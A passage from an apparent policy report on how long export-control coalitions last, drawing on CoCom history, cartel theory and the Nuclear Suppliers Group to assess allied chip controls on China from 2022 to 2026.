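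The best-known breach of CoCom's rules became public in 1987. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, sold eight large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied their control systems. The most advanced machines could cut along nine axes, which helped the shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's rules barred such sales, so Toshiba Machine described the machines as a simpler model in its licence application. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The damage is disputed because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

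In 1988, Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and on federal contracts with their parent companies. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more people to check licences. This went much better for Washington than the pipeline sanctions had. The firms had secretly broken a rule that Japan and Norway officially supported, so both governments could respond by enforcing it better. In 1982, Reagan had tried to impose a rule that the allied governments openly rejected.

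### The effect on Soviet computing

Soviet computer engineers started close to the frontier. Their BESM computer was among the fastest in Europe in the early 1950s. They fell behind in the 1960s, and at the end of that decade Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of continuing to develop most of their own designs. The Soviet bloc's versions appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360.

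Western specialists in the 1980s generally estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in computing and microelectronics, and further behind in the most powerful machines. The difference in quantity was much larger. By the late 1980s, Americans had tens of millions of personal computers, while the Soviet Union had at most a few hundred thousand.

How much of this was due to the embargo is disputed. The best evidence that it hurt is how hard the Soviet Union worked to get around it. In 1981, KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov began giving French intelligence thousands of documents about a huge Soviet programme to acquire Western technology, including microelectronics. The Soviet Union would have had less reason to steal such goods if it could easily have made them. Chipmaking was especially hard to copy because Soviet engineers could learn a stolen chip's design by taking it apart,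 but they still needed precise machines and very pure materials to make it reliably.

Soviet industry also lagged where there was no embargo. Fiat helped build a car factory in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and it made versions of the same car for about four decades. Planners rewarded managers for quantity more than quality, secrecy kept ideas from spreading, and customers could rarely switch suppliers. These problems would have held back Soviet chipmakers even under free trade. In 1979, OTA heard from some people who thought the Soviet Union would have been a stronger military power without CoCom, and from others who thought it could always build its own equipment, however primitive.

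Central planning left the Soviet Union poor at building chipmaking tools, and the embargo made it hard to buy them, so each probably made the other's effect worse. Nobody has shown how many years of the lag each one caused. The Soviet case is therefore a weak guide to how long chip controls can delay a country with competitive private firms. The Soviet lag could overstate that delay, because the Soviet Union had no such firms, or understate it, because today's chokepoints are narrower than most of CoCom's, which often covered goods that several countries could make.

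### How long particular restrictions lasted

| Restriction | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| First China differential | 1952–57 | Britain stopped applying it and others followed |
| Second China differential, 41 of 42 items | Late 1960s–1975 | Better relations between China and the West |
| No exceptions for the Soviet Union | 1980–89 | The Cold War eased |
| Controls on computers | 1958–94 | CoCom closed |
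| Controls on weapons | 1950–94 | CoCom closed, but members kept national controls |

The list counts give a rough failure rate for the early years. By July 1958, members had dropped at least 167 of the 285 items embargoed in January 1952, leaving no more than 41%. If the entries were comparable, that is about 13% a year, far above the 1% that a ten-year strategy can accept. But members presumably dropped the least important goods first, and an EUV machine is much more important than the average item on the 1952 list.

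Even the restrictions that lasted for decades did not stay the same. CoCom's members updated the technical limits as technology advanced, so they could eventually sell computers they had once refused to sell. They were trying to keep the Soviet Union some years behind, not to deny it a fixed level of computing power permanently. CoCom is therefore a reasonable precedent for trying to keep a lead in AI, but a much weaker one for a treaty that would have to keep everyone below a fixed amount of compute for decades.

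### Why CoCom ended, and what replaced it

In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno examines how CoCom's members cooperated effectively through four decades of disagreement. They had always agreed that they should not arm the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In 1992, CoCom set up a forum with the reforming states of the former Soviet bloc and offered to relax its restrictions if those states adopted their own export controls, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a British government file.

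Western governments now wanted Russia to buy their technology and to help keep sensitive goods from other countries. Russia was unlikely to help a committee that existed to embargo it. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, before its members had agreed on a successor. They kept their controls in the meantime, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, and agreed on the new body in December 1995. CoCom's list of nuclear goods went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

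The Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia and was much looser than CoCom. The United States had wanted members to notify one another before they licensed sensitive exports. Nonproarchive's *Pages 55-57 from FCO 177-1357* (2023) summarises a meeting in Bonn at which American, British and French officials disagreed about this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that members got neither a veto over one another's sales nor the right to review them in advance. They agree on what should be on the control lists, and each decides for itself which exports to allow.

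According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, Russia has used Wassenaar's consensus rule since 2022 to block new controls on emerging technologies. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Wassenaar and similar bodies still made incremental updates in 2025, and the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) records a new version of Wassenaar's control lists that December. South Korea became chair in January 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the chair can't overrule a Russian veto.

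## Cartel theory applied to suppliers that refuse to sell

Cartels face a problem much like CoCom's. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to hold back supply so that prices rise. Each member promises to turn down profitable sales, usually with no court to enforce the promise. Economists have records of hundreds of cartels but only a handful of technology embargoes, so cartels may help show how long such promises last. However, a cartel makes its members richer while an embargo loses them sales, which greatly limits the comparison.

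### When it pays to keep the agreement

Suppose several countries make the same chipmaking tool and have agreed not to sell it to China. If one of them quietly sells anyway, its firms can charge high prices because the others are still refusing. That country also keeps much of the security benefit for a while, since a year of its sales only partly undoes the denial. If the countries chose only once, each would do best by selling.

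They choose every year, though, and a country caught selling this year may lose the agreement for good. Economists model this as a repeated game. Let *s* be a country's yearly payoff while everyone keeps the agreement, *d* its payoff in a year of undetected selling, and *p* its yearly payoff once the agreement has collapsed and everyone sells. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *s*/(1 − *δ*). Selling for a year and then living with the collapse is worth *d* + *δp*/(1 − *δ*). The agreement therefore holds if

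*δ* ≥ (*d* − *s*)/(*d* − *p*)

If *s* = 4, *d* = 7 and *p* = 2, the threshold is (7 − 4)/(7 − 2) = 0.6. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the agreement, because its discounted payoffs total 40 if it does and 25 if it cheats. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 cheats, because it gets 9 from cheating and 8 from keeping the agreement. The payoffs here and below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any chip supplier.

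The agreement also loses its value if China finds a substitute. Suppose this happens with probability *h* each year, and all payoffs are zero afterwards. Then *δ*(1 − *h*) replaces *δ* in the condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, the condition becomes 0.9(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.6, so cooperation survives only if *h* is at most one third.

More realistic assumptions lower the limit of one third on the yearly risk of substitution. If a country can sell for *k* years before anyone notices, the condition becomes [*δ*(1 − *h*)]ᵏ ≥ 0.6. With a 10% yearly chance of substitution, the agreement survives a delay of two years but not three. Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union began in 1982 and became public only in 1987. Turnover in office can also lower the limit. A minister who has a 25% chance of leaving office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has an effective discount factor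 of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Such a minister would cheat if the yearly chance of substitution were above one ninth, even if detection took only a year.

Expectations about Chinese progress can therefore break a coalition before the progress happens. Suppose everybody knows the year in which China will succeed. In the last year before that, suppliers have no future cooperation to protect by refusing to sell, so all of them sell. Since they can foresee this, they have no cooperation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments don't know the date and don't reason so far ahead. But if they widely believed that China would have its own tools by 2030, they would have less reason to refuse sales in 2028. Toolmakers who want to sell therefore have a reason to spread such forecasts.

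### Members who would welcome a collapse

In a price cartel, *s* is above *p* because the members share a monopoly's profit until the cartel collapses and they have to compete. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of cartel research, gives the textbook case, in which *n* equal firms earn no excess profit after a collapse. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Cheating is more tempting in a larger cartel because each member gets a smaller share of the joint profit but could still briefly capture the whole market.

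Members of a denial coalition give up sales in return for security. If an ally values the denial less than the lost sales, its *p* is above its *s*. With *s* = 1, *p* = 2 and *d* = 7, the threshold is 1.2, and no discount factor can be that high. Threatening to end the agreement would not deter this ally, because it would prefer that outcome. It might leave openly instead of cheating in secret.

Only a payment or an outside punishment can keep such a member from leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of about 1.7 a year would be just enough, provided it stopped once the selling was discovered. A punishment that lowered the ally's payoff after leaving by the same amount each year would also work. The MATCH Act relies on punishment, threatening allies with American controls on their firms.

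Outsiders can't easily tell which allies need this pressure. The Netherlands may keep its EUV ban because it values denying China the machines more than the revenue from selling them, or because it wants to avoid a fight with Washington. It would behave the same way in both cases, so outsiders would find out which is true only if the American pressure stopped.

The value of the lost sales also changes with the market. Makers of high-bandwidth memory can currently sell everything they produce, so turning away Chinese buyers costs them little. Once the memory shortage ends, the same refusal could cost them billions of dollars a year. Levenstein and Suslow describe a well-known model in which price cartels come under the greatest strain in booms, because a member that cheats can then take more sales from the others. A boom outside China instead helps a denial coalition, as long as its members'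 factories are full.

### Telling cheating from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that secret cheating is what usually undermines cartels, so policing one is mainly a problem of information. A firm that loses customers can't immediately tell whether a partner is undercutting it or it has been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which you expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50. With a fair die, you would still lose 20 or more about 8% of the time, so losing 20 is weak evidence of cheating. You would lose 40 or more out of 100 only about 2% of the time, and 400 or more out of 1,000 practically never.

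Edward Green and Robert Porter built this uncertainty into a model in 1984. Their firms can see the market price but not one another's output. When the price falls unexpectedly, they start a price war, even though weak demand may be the cause. Otherwise, firms could cheat without being punished. After a while they cooperate again. An apparent series of failed cartels may therefore be a single cartel enforcing its rules.

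A denial coalition can't use this method as freely as a cartel, which can raise its prices again after a price war. If the United States punished a Japanese violation by letting American firms sell to China for a year, the machines would stay in Chinese fabs, and the most the United States could do later is stop servicing them. The punishment would undermine the coalition's own purpose, so a potential cheat has reason to doubt that anyone would carry it out.

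Sales of large tools are fairly easy to detect. Roche, a Swiss member of the vitamin B2 cartel, monitored its partner Takeda through Japanese export statistics, since Takeda was the only member producing in Japan. Washington can similarly monitor Dutch and Japanese toolmakers through Chinese customs data, as long as China keeps publishing it. But when imports rise, Chinese chipmakers may be stockpiling machines that are still legal, or the exporting government may be granting licences more freely, and the data can't distinguish the two. For AI chips, the problem is mostly smuggling. Smugglers profit whether or not the coalition survives, so the threat of its collapse doesn't deter them.

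### Suppliers outside the agreement

In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out two stability tests for a cartel that doesn't include every firm. The cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Outsiders to a price cartel often profit more than its members, because they get the high price without cutting their own output.

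Suppose two countries could each supply everything China wants. Denial works only if both refuse to sell. If both value denial more than the revenue, neither gains by openly selling, because that would end the denial. But once one is selling, the other gives up revenue without denying China anything if it refuses. The United States was close to this position with many goods after Britain dropped the China differential in 1957. A smaller supplier has a stronger reason to sell. If it can meet only a tenth of Chinese demand, denial still mostly works without its cooperation, and it can charge very high prices.

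New producers can damage a cartel as much as existing ones can. Chinese firms' share of the world market for vitamin B6 grew from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt failed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt. High barriers to entry are a large part of why some cartels last, and chipmaking tools are far harder to copy than vitamins.

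A denial coalition also attracts a more determined entrant than a price cartel does. A new vitamin maker has to earn a profit eventually, but a government that can't buy a tool may fund a domestic version even at a heavy loss. Levenstein and Suslow note that bargaining problems sometimes shrink as cartel members learn to work together, while entry becomes more likely over time. A denial coalition could likewise become politically steadier as Chinese substitutes become more likely.

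### How long cartels last

Cartel lifespans vary widely. The average ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across the statistical studies in Levenstein and Suslow's survey. The survey also covers case studies of 19 industries, with 50 cartel episodes. The median episode lasted six years, but a few cartels lasted for decades and raised the mean to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

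The best recent figures on how long cartels last come from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), which covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust investigation | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
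| Growth of outside competitors | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Together, the 81 cartels operated for 654 years, so about 12% of them ended each year. No antitrust authority can prosecute the Netherlands for refusing to sell lithography machines, so a rate for chip controls should exclude the cartels that prosecutors ended. Amnesty, outside competition and cheating ended 30 cartels, or 4.6% a year. The amnesty cases are hard to classify because some members confessed when their cartel was already failing, as Shell did a few weeks after the wax cartel's members failed to agree on prices. Others might have carried on for years if there had been no prosecutors. Excluding the amnesty cases lowers the rate to 2% a year.

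A coalition with a 2% annual risk of collapse has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, and one with a 4.6% risk has a 62% chance. Both risks are too high for a ten-year AI strategy, which can tolerate about 1% a year, but low enough for a two-year strategy, which can tolerate about 5%. The risk is probably higher for a coalition that refuses to sell, because the members of these cartels were making money from them.

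The sample isn't representative either. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates suggest that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?*, examine how much this could bias estimates of cartel lifespans. Levenstein and Suslow suspect they missed many very short cartels, which would make the true average lifespan lower.

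Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's argument would suggest. In the case studies, entry ended just over a third of the cartel episodes, while cheating ended only three. In some older studies, internal conflict accounts for around half of all failures, but that figure includes disagreements over market shares as well as cheating. Many cartels tolerate a little cheating. For chip controls, this suggests that some smuggling needn't end them, and that they are at greater risk when members have to renegotiate, for example because Chinese firms have found a way around the existing rules.

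Cartels that punished a member were about four times as likely to collapse on their own in a given year, perhaps because only troubled cartels need to punish anyone. Cartels that had agreed in advance to compensate members for lost sales were much less likely to collapse. A cartel was also more than three times as likely to break up if one of its members couldn't cover its interest payments, which fits the prediction that impatient members cheat.

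The number of members had no detectable effect on how long these cartels lasted, and Levenstein and Suslow knew of no earlier statistical study that had found one. Theorists expect small cartels to be more stable, and Drezner expected the same of small sanctions coalitions. Most of these cartels were in highly concentrated industries, though, so the data may not show how much less stable a large group would be.

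### Which chokepoints need a coalition

The market shares below are the ones that Lin, Epoch AI, Sastry and colleagues, and Fedasiuk and Torres report.

| Technology | Main suppliers | Governments that must refuse | Incentive to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, all of it | Netherlands | Large lost sales, but no rival can take them |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML about 90%, Nikon most of the rest | Netherlands and Japan | Large for ASML; Nikon could win back a market if ASML withdrew |
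| Deposition tools | US firms, 91% of plasma tools | United States, with Japan and the Netherlands agreeing not to fill the gap | Strong for a newcomer that would have China to itself |
| Etching tools | US firms 84% of one main type, Tokyo Electron 60% of the other | United States and Japan | Strong for both if the other withdraws |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and United States | Weak during the shortage, strong after it |
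| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, over 90% of data-centre graphics processors | United States | Large sales for American firms, and high profits for smugglers |
| Manufacture of Chinese chip designs | TSMC, about 90% at advanced nodes | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | Moderate while TSMC's factories are full |

The Dutch government can keep EUV lithography machines from China without a coalition, because China can't buy them anywhere else. The repeated game hardly applies, since there is no other seller who might stop holding back if the Dutch sold. The Dutch need only weigh the value of denial against the value of the sales, and consider what the United States would do to them if they sold. Finished AI chips are similar, except that the United States decides. Allies can help by catching smugglers and closing rented data centres, but they can't stop the United States from selling.

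Controls on etching and deposition tools need a coalition, because Dutch and Japanese firms could make the sales that American firms give up. The cartel model fits these tools best, since each supplying country would gain from selling while the others refuse.

The Netherlands supplies far more of the immersion lithography market than Japan does. Japanese restraint would therefore achieve almost nothing if the Dutch sold freely to China. If only Japan sold, Nikon would need years to expand, but Chinese purchases would fund the expansion. Japan thus has the stronger reason to stay outside the controls, although the Netherlands gives up more revenue by taking part.

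In memory, South Korea and the United States would both have to refuse to sell. HBM is made of DRAM chips, and American and European authorities convicted DRAM makers of fixing prices around 2000. But those firms colluded to make money, so their experience doesn't help two governments that want them to give up sales.

A denial is more likely to last if it depends on only one government. Suppose each government has a 3% chance every year of permanently dropping its controls, independently of the others. If one government controls the technology, the denial has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. If firms in two countries could supply China, both governments have to refuse, and the chance is 54%. With three governments, it is 40%.

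Denial is more likely to last when two countries make different parts of the same machine. ASML's EUV machines contain light sources from California and mirrors from the German company Zeiss. If the Dutch and American governments can each block a sale, denial ends only when both have given up, and the calculated chance that it lasts ten years is 93%. Adding countries to a supply chain therefore strengthens denial if each makes something the others need, but weakens it if they are rivals. The American block is less certain than the calculation assumes, because ASML could try to replace American parts. Governments also influence one another, so a Dutch decision to sell might persuade Washington to give up too.

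### The nuclear market as a precedent

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) is the nearest application of cartel theory to technology denial. Its theory concerns states that want nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly, the countries that compete to sell them nuclear technology, and "thwarters", the great powers that try to prevent dangerous sales. When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get better equipment, lower prices and looser rules on use. Thwarters therefore try to organise the suppliers into a cartel.

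India benefited from competition among nuclear suppliers in the 1950s. It told the British that two other governments were likely to help it build a reactor, and in 1955 it got a British reactor design that was better than the one France had offered. Canada and the United States supplied another reactor and the heavy water to run it. American know-how also helped India build a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and India carried out a nuclear test in 1974.

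The United States and the Soviet Union responded the next year by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce material for bombs, to countries that didn't already have them. France and West Germany joined only under pressure from Washington and Moscow. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

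South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea also wanted, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. In repeated-game terms, France valued the sale more than denying South Korea the plant, so Washington couldn't have kept France from selling by warning that the cartel might collapse.

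The cartel never included every supplier. Pakistan stayed outside and supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. Gheorghe treats these cases as exceptions because few buyers dared to deal with outsiders, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

Other scholars explain the same history without cartels. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks that a growing set of treaties and norms, beginning with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, more easily explains the decline. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test that some technology was too dangerous to sell, which would have made them more careful without a cartel. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, puts more weight on each supplier's strategic position than on competition for customers. Kroenig's approach suggests that the United States, whose military position China threatens most directly, would keep its chip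 controls longer than the Netherlands.

Gheorghe also predicts that nuclear cartels will weaken as China and Russia challenge American power, because rival great powers find it hard to police suppliers together. Early points out that nobody can test this yet. The prediction also doesn't transfer easily to chips. Washington and Moscow jointly denied nuclear technology to third countries, whereas America's main rival is now the buyer. The important chip suppliers are all American partners, and fear of China could bring them closer together. But the chip coalition depends on a single thwarter, the United States, and if it lost interest, nobody else would have the means to discipline the suppliers.

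The chip coalition can survive leaks that would have defeated the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because a single shipment of chips barely changes what China can do, whereas a single enrichment plant can give a country a bomb. But the coalition also has to restrict thousands of ordinary commercial sales every year, in an industry far larger than the trade in enrichment plants.

### Objections to the comparison

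Levenstein and Suslow excluded state-run cartels such as OPEC from their survey. Governments want economic stability and political influence as well as profit, and they can enforce agreements in ways that firms can't, so the usual models don't describe them well. This is a serious objection to using the cartel data for chip controls. A Dutch minister can forbid ASML to export a machine and prosecute it if it disobeys, which no cartel could do to a member. Japanese export cartels with active government support had the longest average duration in the survey, ten years. State backing may therefore help, although those cartels were still making money for their members.

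Governments also usually loosen controls openly rather than by cheating in secret, through published rules, licences and exemptions, and often after arguing with their partners for months. The British government, for example, told Parliament that it was ending the China differential. The detection models therefore apply better to smuggling and lenient licensing than to open withdrawal. For open withdrawal, the useful part of the theory is the comparison of *s* and *p*.

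Customers in most cartel studies can do little except complain or look for another supplier. Stigler expected large buyers to break cartels by tempting members with large orders. Levenstein and Suslow found that large buyers had no significant effect, possibly because they often accepted a discount and left the cartel alone. China can offer large orders, but it can also withhold raw materials and punish a country's other exporters. Refusing to sell to China can therefore do a country more economic harm, so the finding about ordinary customers gives little reassurance that the chip controls will last.

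The allies also have more to lose than the chip agreement, which is the only loss the model includes. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence and trade with it in thousands of other goods. Levenstein and Suslow note that sellers who meet in several markets can sustain collusion more easily, because a seller who cheats in one market can lose business in the others. Similarly, an ally that would gain from selling chipmaking tools may refuse because it could lose American protection or trade. This reason to refuse weakens the more the United States uses its alliances to win other disputes, or the less its allies trust its promises to defend them.

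## The allied chip controls from 2022 to 2026

No ally has publicly lifted a major control on chipmaking tools since the United States began assembling its coalition in 2022. The largest loosening has come from the United States itself, which now considers selling China the kind of AI chips it refused to sell for more than three years. Meanwhile, Congress is trying to make the Netherlands and Japan give up more tool sales, and the Dutch government is openly resisting.

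### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. According to CSIS, the administration moved quickly because Chinese companies were already buying tools as fast as they could in case controls came, and because it wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

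The tool controls targeted factories that could make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory of comparable sophistication. Eleven types of tool are useful only for such chips, and the US government would normally refuse to license their sale to any Chinese-owned factory. Many more tools can make both old and new chips, and American firms could go on selling these to a Chinese factory as long as it made only older chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre factories therefore lost access to both kinds of tool, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy the general-purpose ones. This let American toolmakers keep most of their Chinese business, but the controls depended on what each factory made, which could change.

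The chip controls had a similar weakness, because they applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100, exceeded both, so it designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower links and almost the same computing power. A year later, the United States dropped the link-speed test, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes far more slowly than an H100 but has plenty of fast memory, and sold it to China legally from 2024.

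### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached what some officials described to CSIS as an "understanding" rather than a formal deal. CSIS's sources said the two allies had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to keep their firms from selling substitutes for the tools that American firms could no longer sell. The three governments kept the terms secret, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

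The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether everyone is keeping to the agreement. CSIS notes that Dutch officials could switch from reviewing certain licence applications case by case to refusing nearly all of them without publishing the change. They could presumably also switch back without publishing it.

The national rules came months later. Japan's took effect in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines. In October, the United States claimed authority over exports of two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese chip factories. The Dutch government took over licensing of those two models from the United States in September 2024 and kept the restriction in place. In April 2025, it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection tools.

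Dutch controls have become stricter several times since the understanding, though usually after American pressure. Both the Dutch and Japanese controls have survived changes of prime minister. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest found that a change of leader makes a government more likely to abandon sanctions. The United States fits this finding best so far among the chip suppliers.

### Buying ahead of the rules

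Each new control came with advance notice, and Chinese firms used the time to buy. The Dutch government announced its controls on DUV lithography machines in March 2023. They took effect in September, but ASML had licences to keep shipping the restricted machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Just before the licences ran out, the Dutch government partly revoked one of them, reportedly at the US government's request.

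A backlog of Chinese orders also contributed to the surge. ASML had been unable to fill many of them because its other customers wanted the same machines. When some of those customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML shipped what Chinese firms had already ordered.

| Year | China's share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | Nearly a third |
| 2026 | About 20% (forecast) |

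Other toolmakers had the same experience. In early 2024, Applied Materials and Lam Research each made over 40% of their sales in China, and Tokyo Electron made about half. Nearly all of the five largest firms' tool sales to Chinese buyers in 2024 were legal. A committee of the US House of Representatives later calculated that these sales totaled $38 billion, 66% more than in 2022.

This shortens the time during which the tool controls are effective. A machine that arrived in December 2023 can run for many years, so the controls constrain a chipmaker that stocked up only once it needs more machines than it has. A six-month gap between announcing a control and enforcing it may therefore shorten its effect by much more than six months.

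It also means that the coalition's first years were a weak test of the allies' willingness to bear costs. ASML's sales in China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, from about €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion, while the Dutch government was restricting them. The company lost some sales because of the controls, but Dutch ministers never had to explain a collapse in its business. China's share of ASML's sales is now falling, probably in part because the AI boom has raised sales elsewhere. If demand outside China weakens while the controls tighten, their cost to the Dutch will become clearer.

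### The dispute over servicing

Restrictions on servicing can degrade machines China has already bought. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment by specialists. Without this support, they gradually become less accurate and break down more often. The 2022 US rules barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

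ASML's other engineers could keep servicing machines in China. In 2024, the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing too, but neither agreed to a general ban. One reason is that a ban would break promises firms made when their sales were legal. It could also deprive Dutch officials of information, since ASML's engineers see where its machines are and what condition they are in. But a servicing ban would reduce the number of good chips made by machines already in China, which a new export ban cannot do.

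Both allies also had to consider how China would respond. In 2023, shortly after the Dutch published their rules, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks.

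### South Korea's different position

South Korea was not part of the 2023 understanding, and Washington has controlled its firms mostly through American law. Samsung and SK Hynix both have large memory factories in China that need American tools. In October 2022, Washington gave them permission to keep buying the tools for one year. According to CSIS, a senior Commerce Department official said in February 2023 that the next arrangement would probably limit how advanced those factories could become. Later that year, Washington made the permission open-ended.

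In 2023, China began a security review of the American memory firm Micron that led to a partial ban on its products. In its first request to hold back sales, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's customers. But a South Korean vice minister said publicly that this was for the companies to decide. The sales Micron lost were of ordinary memory chips that do little for AI, so the episode is better evidence of the Korean government's dislike of directing its firms than of its view of AI controls.

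In December 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and used an extraterritorial rule to cover Korean products. It also exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, from its new rule on foreign chipmaking tools. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the open-ended permission for the Korean factories in China. In December, shortly before the withdrawal took effect, it gave them annual licences for 2026 instead.

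Annual licences give Washington leverage over both companies. They also mean that South Korea's restraint on memory sales depends heavily on an American decision. If Washington dropped its controls, the Dutch would still have their own lithography rules, but South Korea has no comparable rule for memory, so its firms could presumably resume sales soon afterwards.

### American reversals

American chip controls mostly tightened under President Biden. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of his administration's last measures, tried to cover the whole world. It gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China. The European Commission criticised the inclusion of 17 EU members, among them Poland, in the capped group. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies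 had to comply, and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

Withdrawing the rule pleased the countries it would have capped, but it also deprived the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea of a privilege that most countries would not have had. That privilege would have helped compensate them for the sales they were giving up.

In April 2025, the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to talks over Chinese rare earths, which American manufacturers badly needed.

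A larger change followed in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips in this class. The conditions include testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

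| American restriction | Introduced | Reversed or eased | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| H20 ban | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | September 2025 | November 2025, suspended for a year | 6 weeks |
| Ban on chips of the H200's class | October 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years and 3 months |

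The H200 decision is the most important of these for durability because it loosened an established control. The other three restrictions were new, and governments often revise new rules after companies complain. Still, since 2025 the chip coalition's leader has changed policy more often than its followers have, the reverse of what most research on sanctions assumes.

The reasons for the reversals may matter as much as their number. The administration linked its reversal on the H20 to rare earths, and it suspended the rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce with Beijing. China now has reason to think it can get some American controls lifted by offering, or threatening to withhold, something the United States wants. A coalition whose only aim was to deny China chips would never allow such a trade.

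The loosening has had less effect on China's chip supply than the announcements suggested, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter after the August deal, compared with billions a quarter before the ban. China was also slow to let its companies order the H200. But the US government can't count on Beijing to keep discouraging purchases.

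### How American chip sales affect the allies

Blocking ASML from selling a machine to SMIC reduces China's supply of AI chips only if China can't get equivalent chips elsewhere. Once Nvidia can supply China with H200s, blocking the sale harms China less, so the Dutch give up the same revenue for a smaller gain in security.

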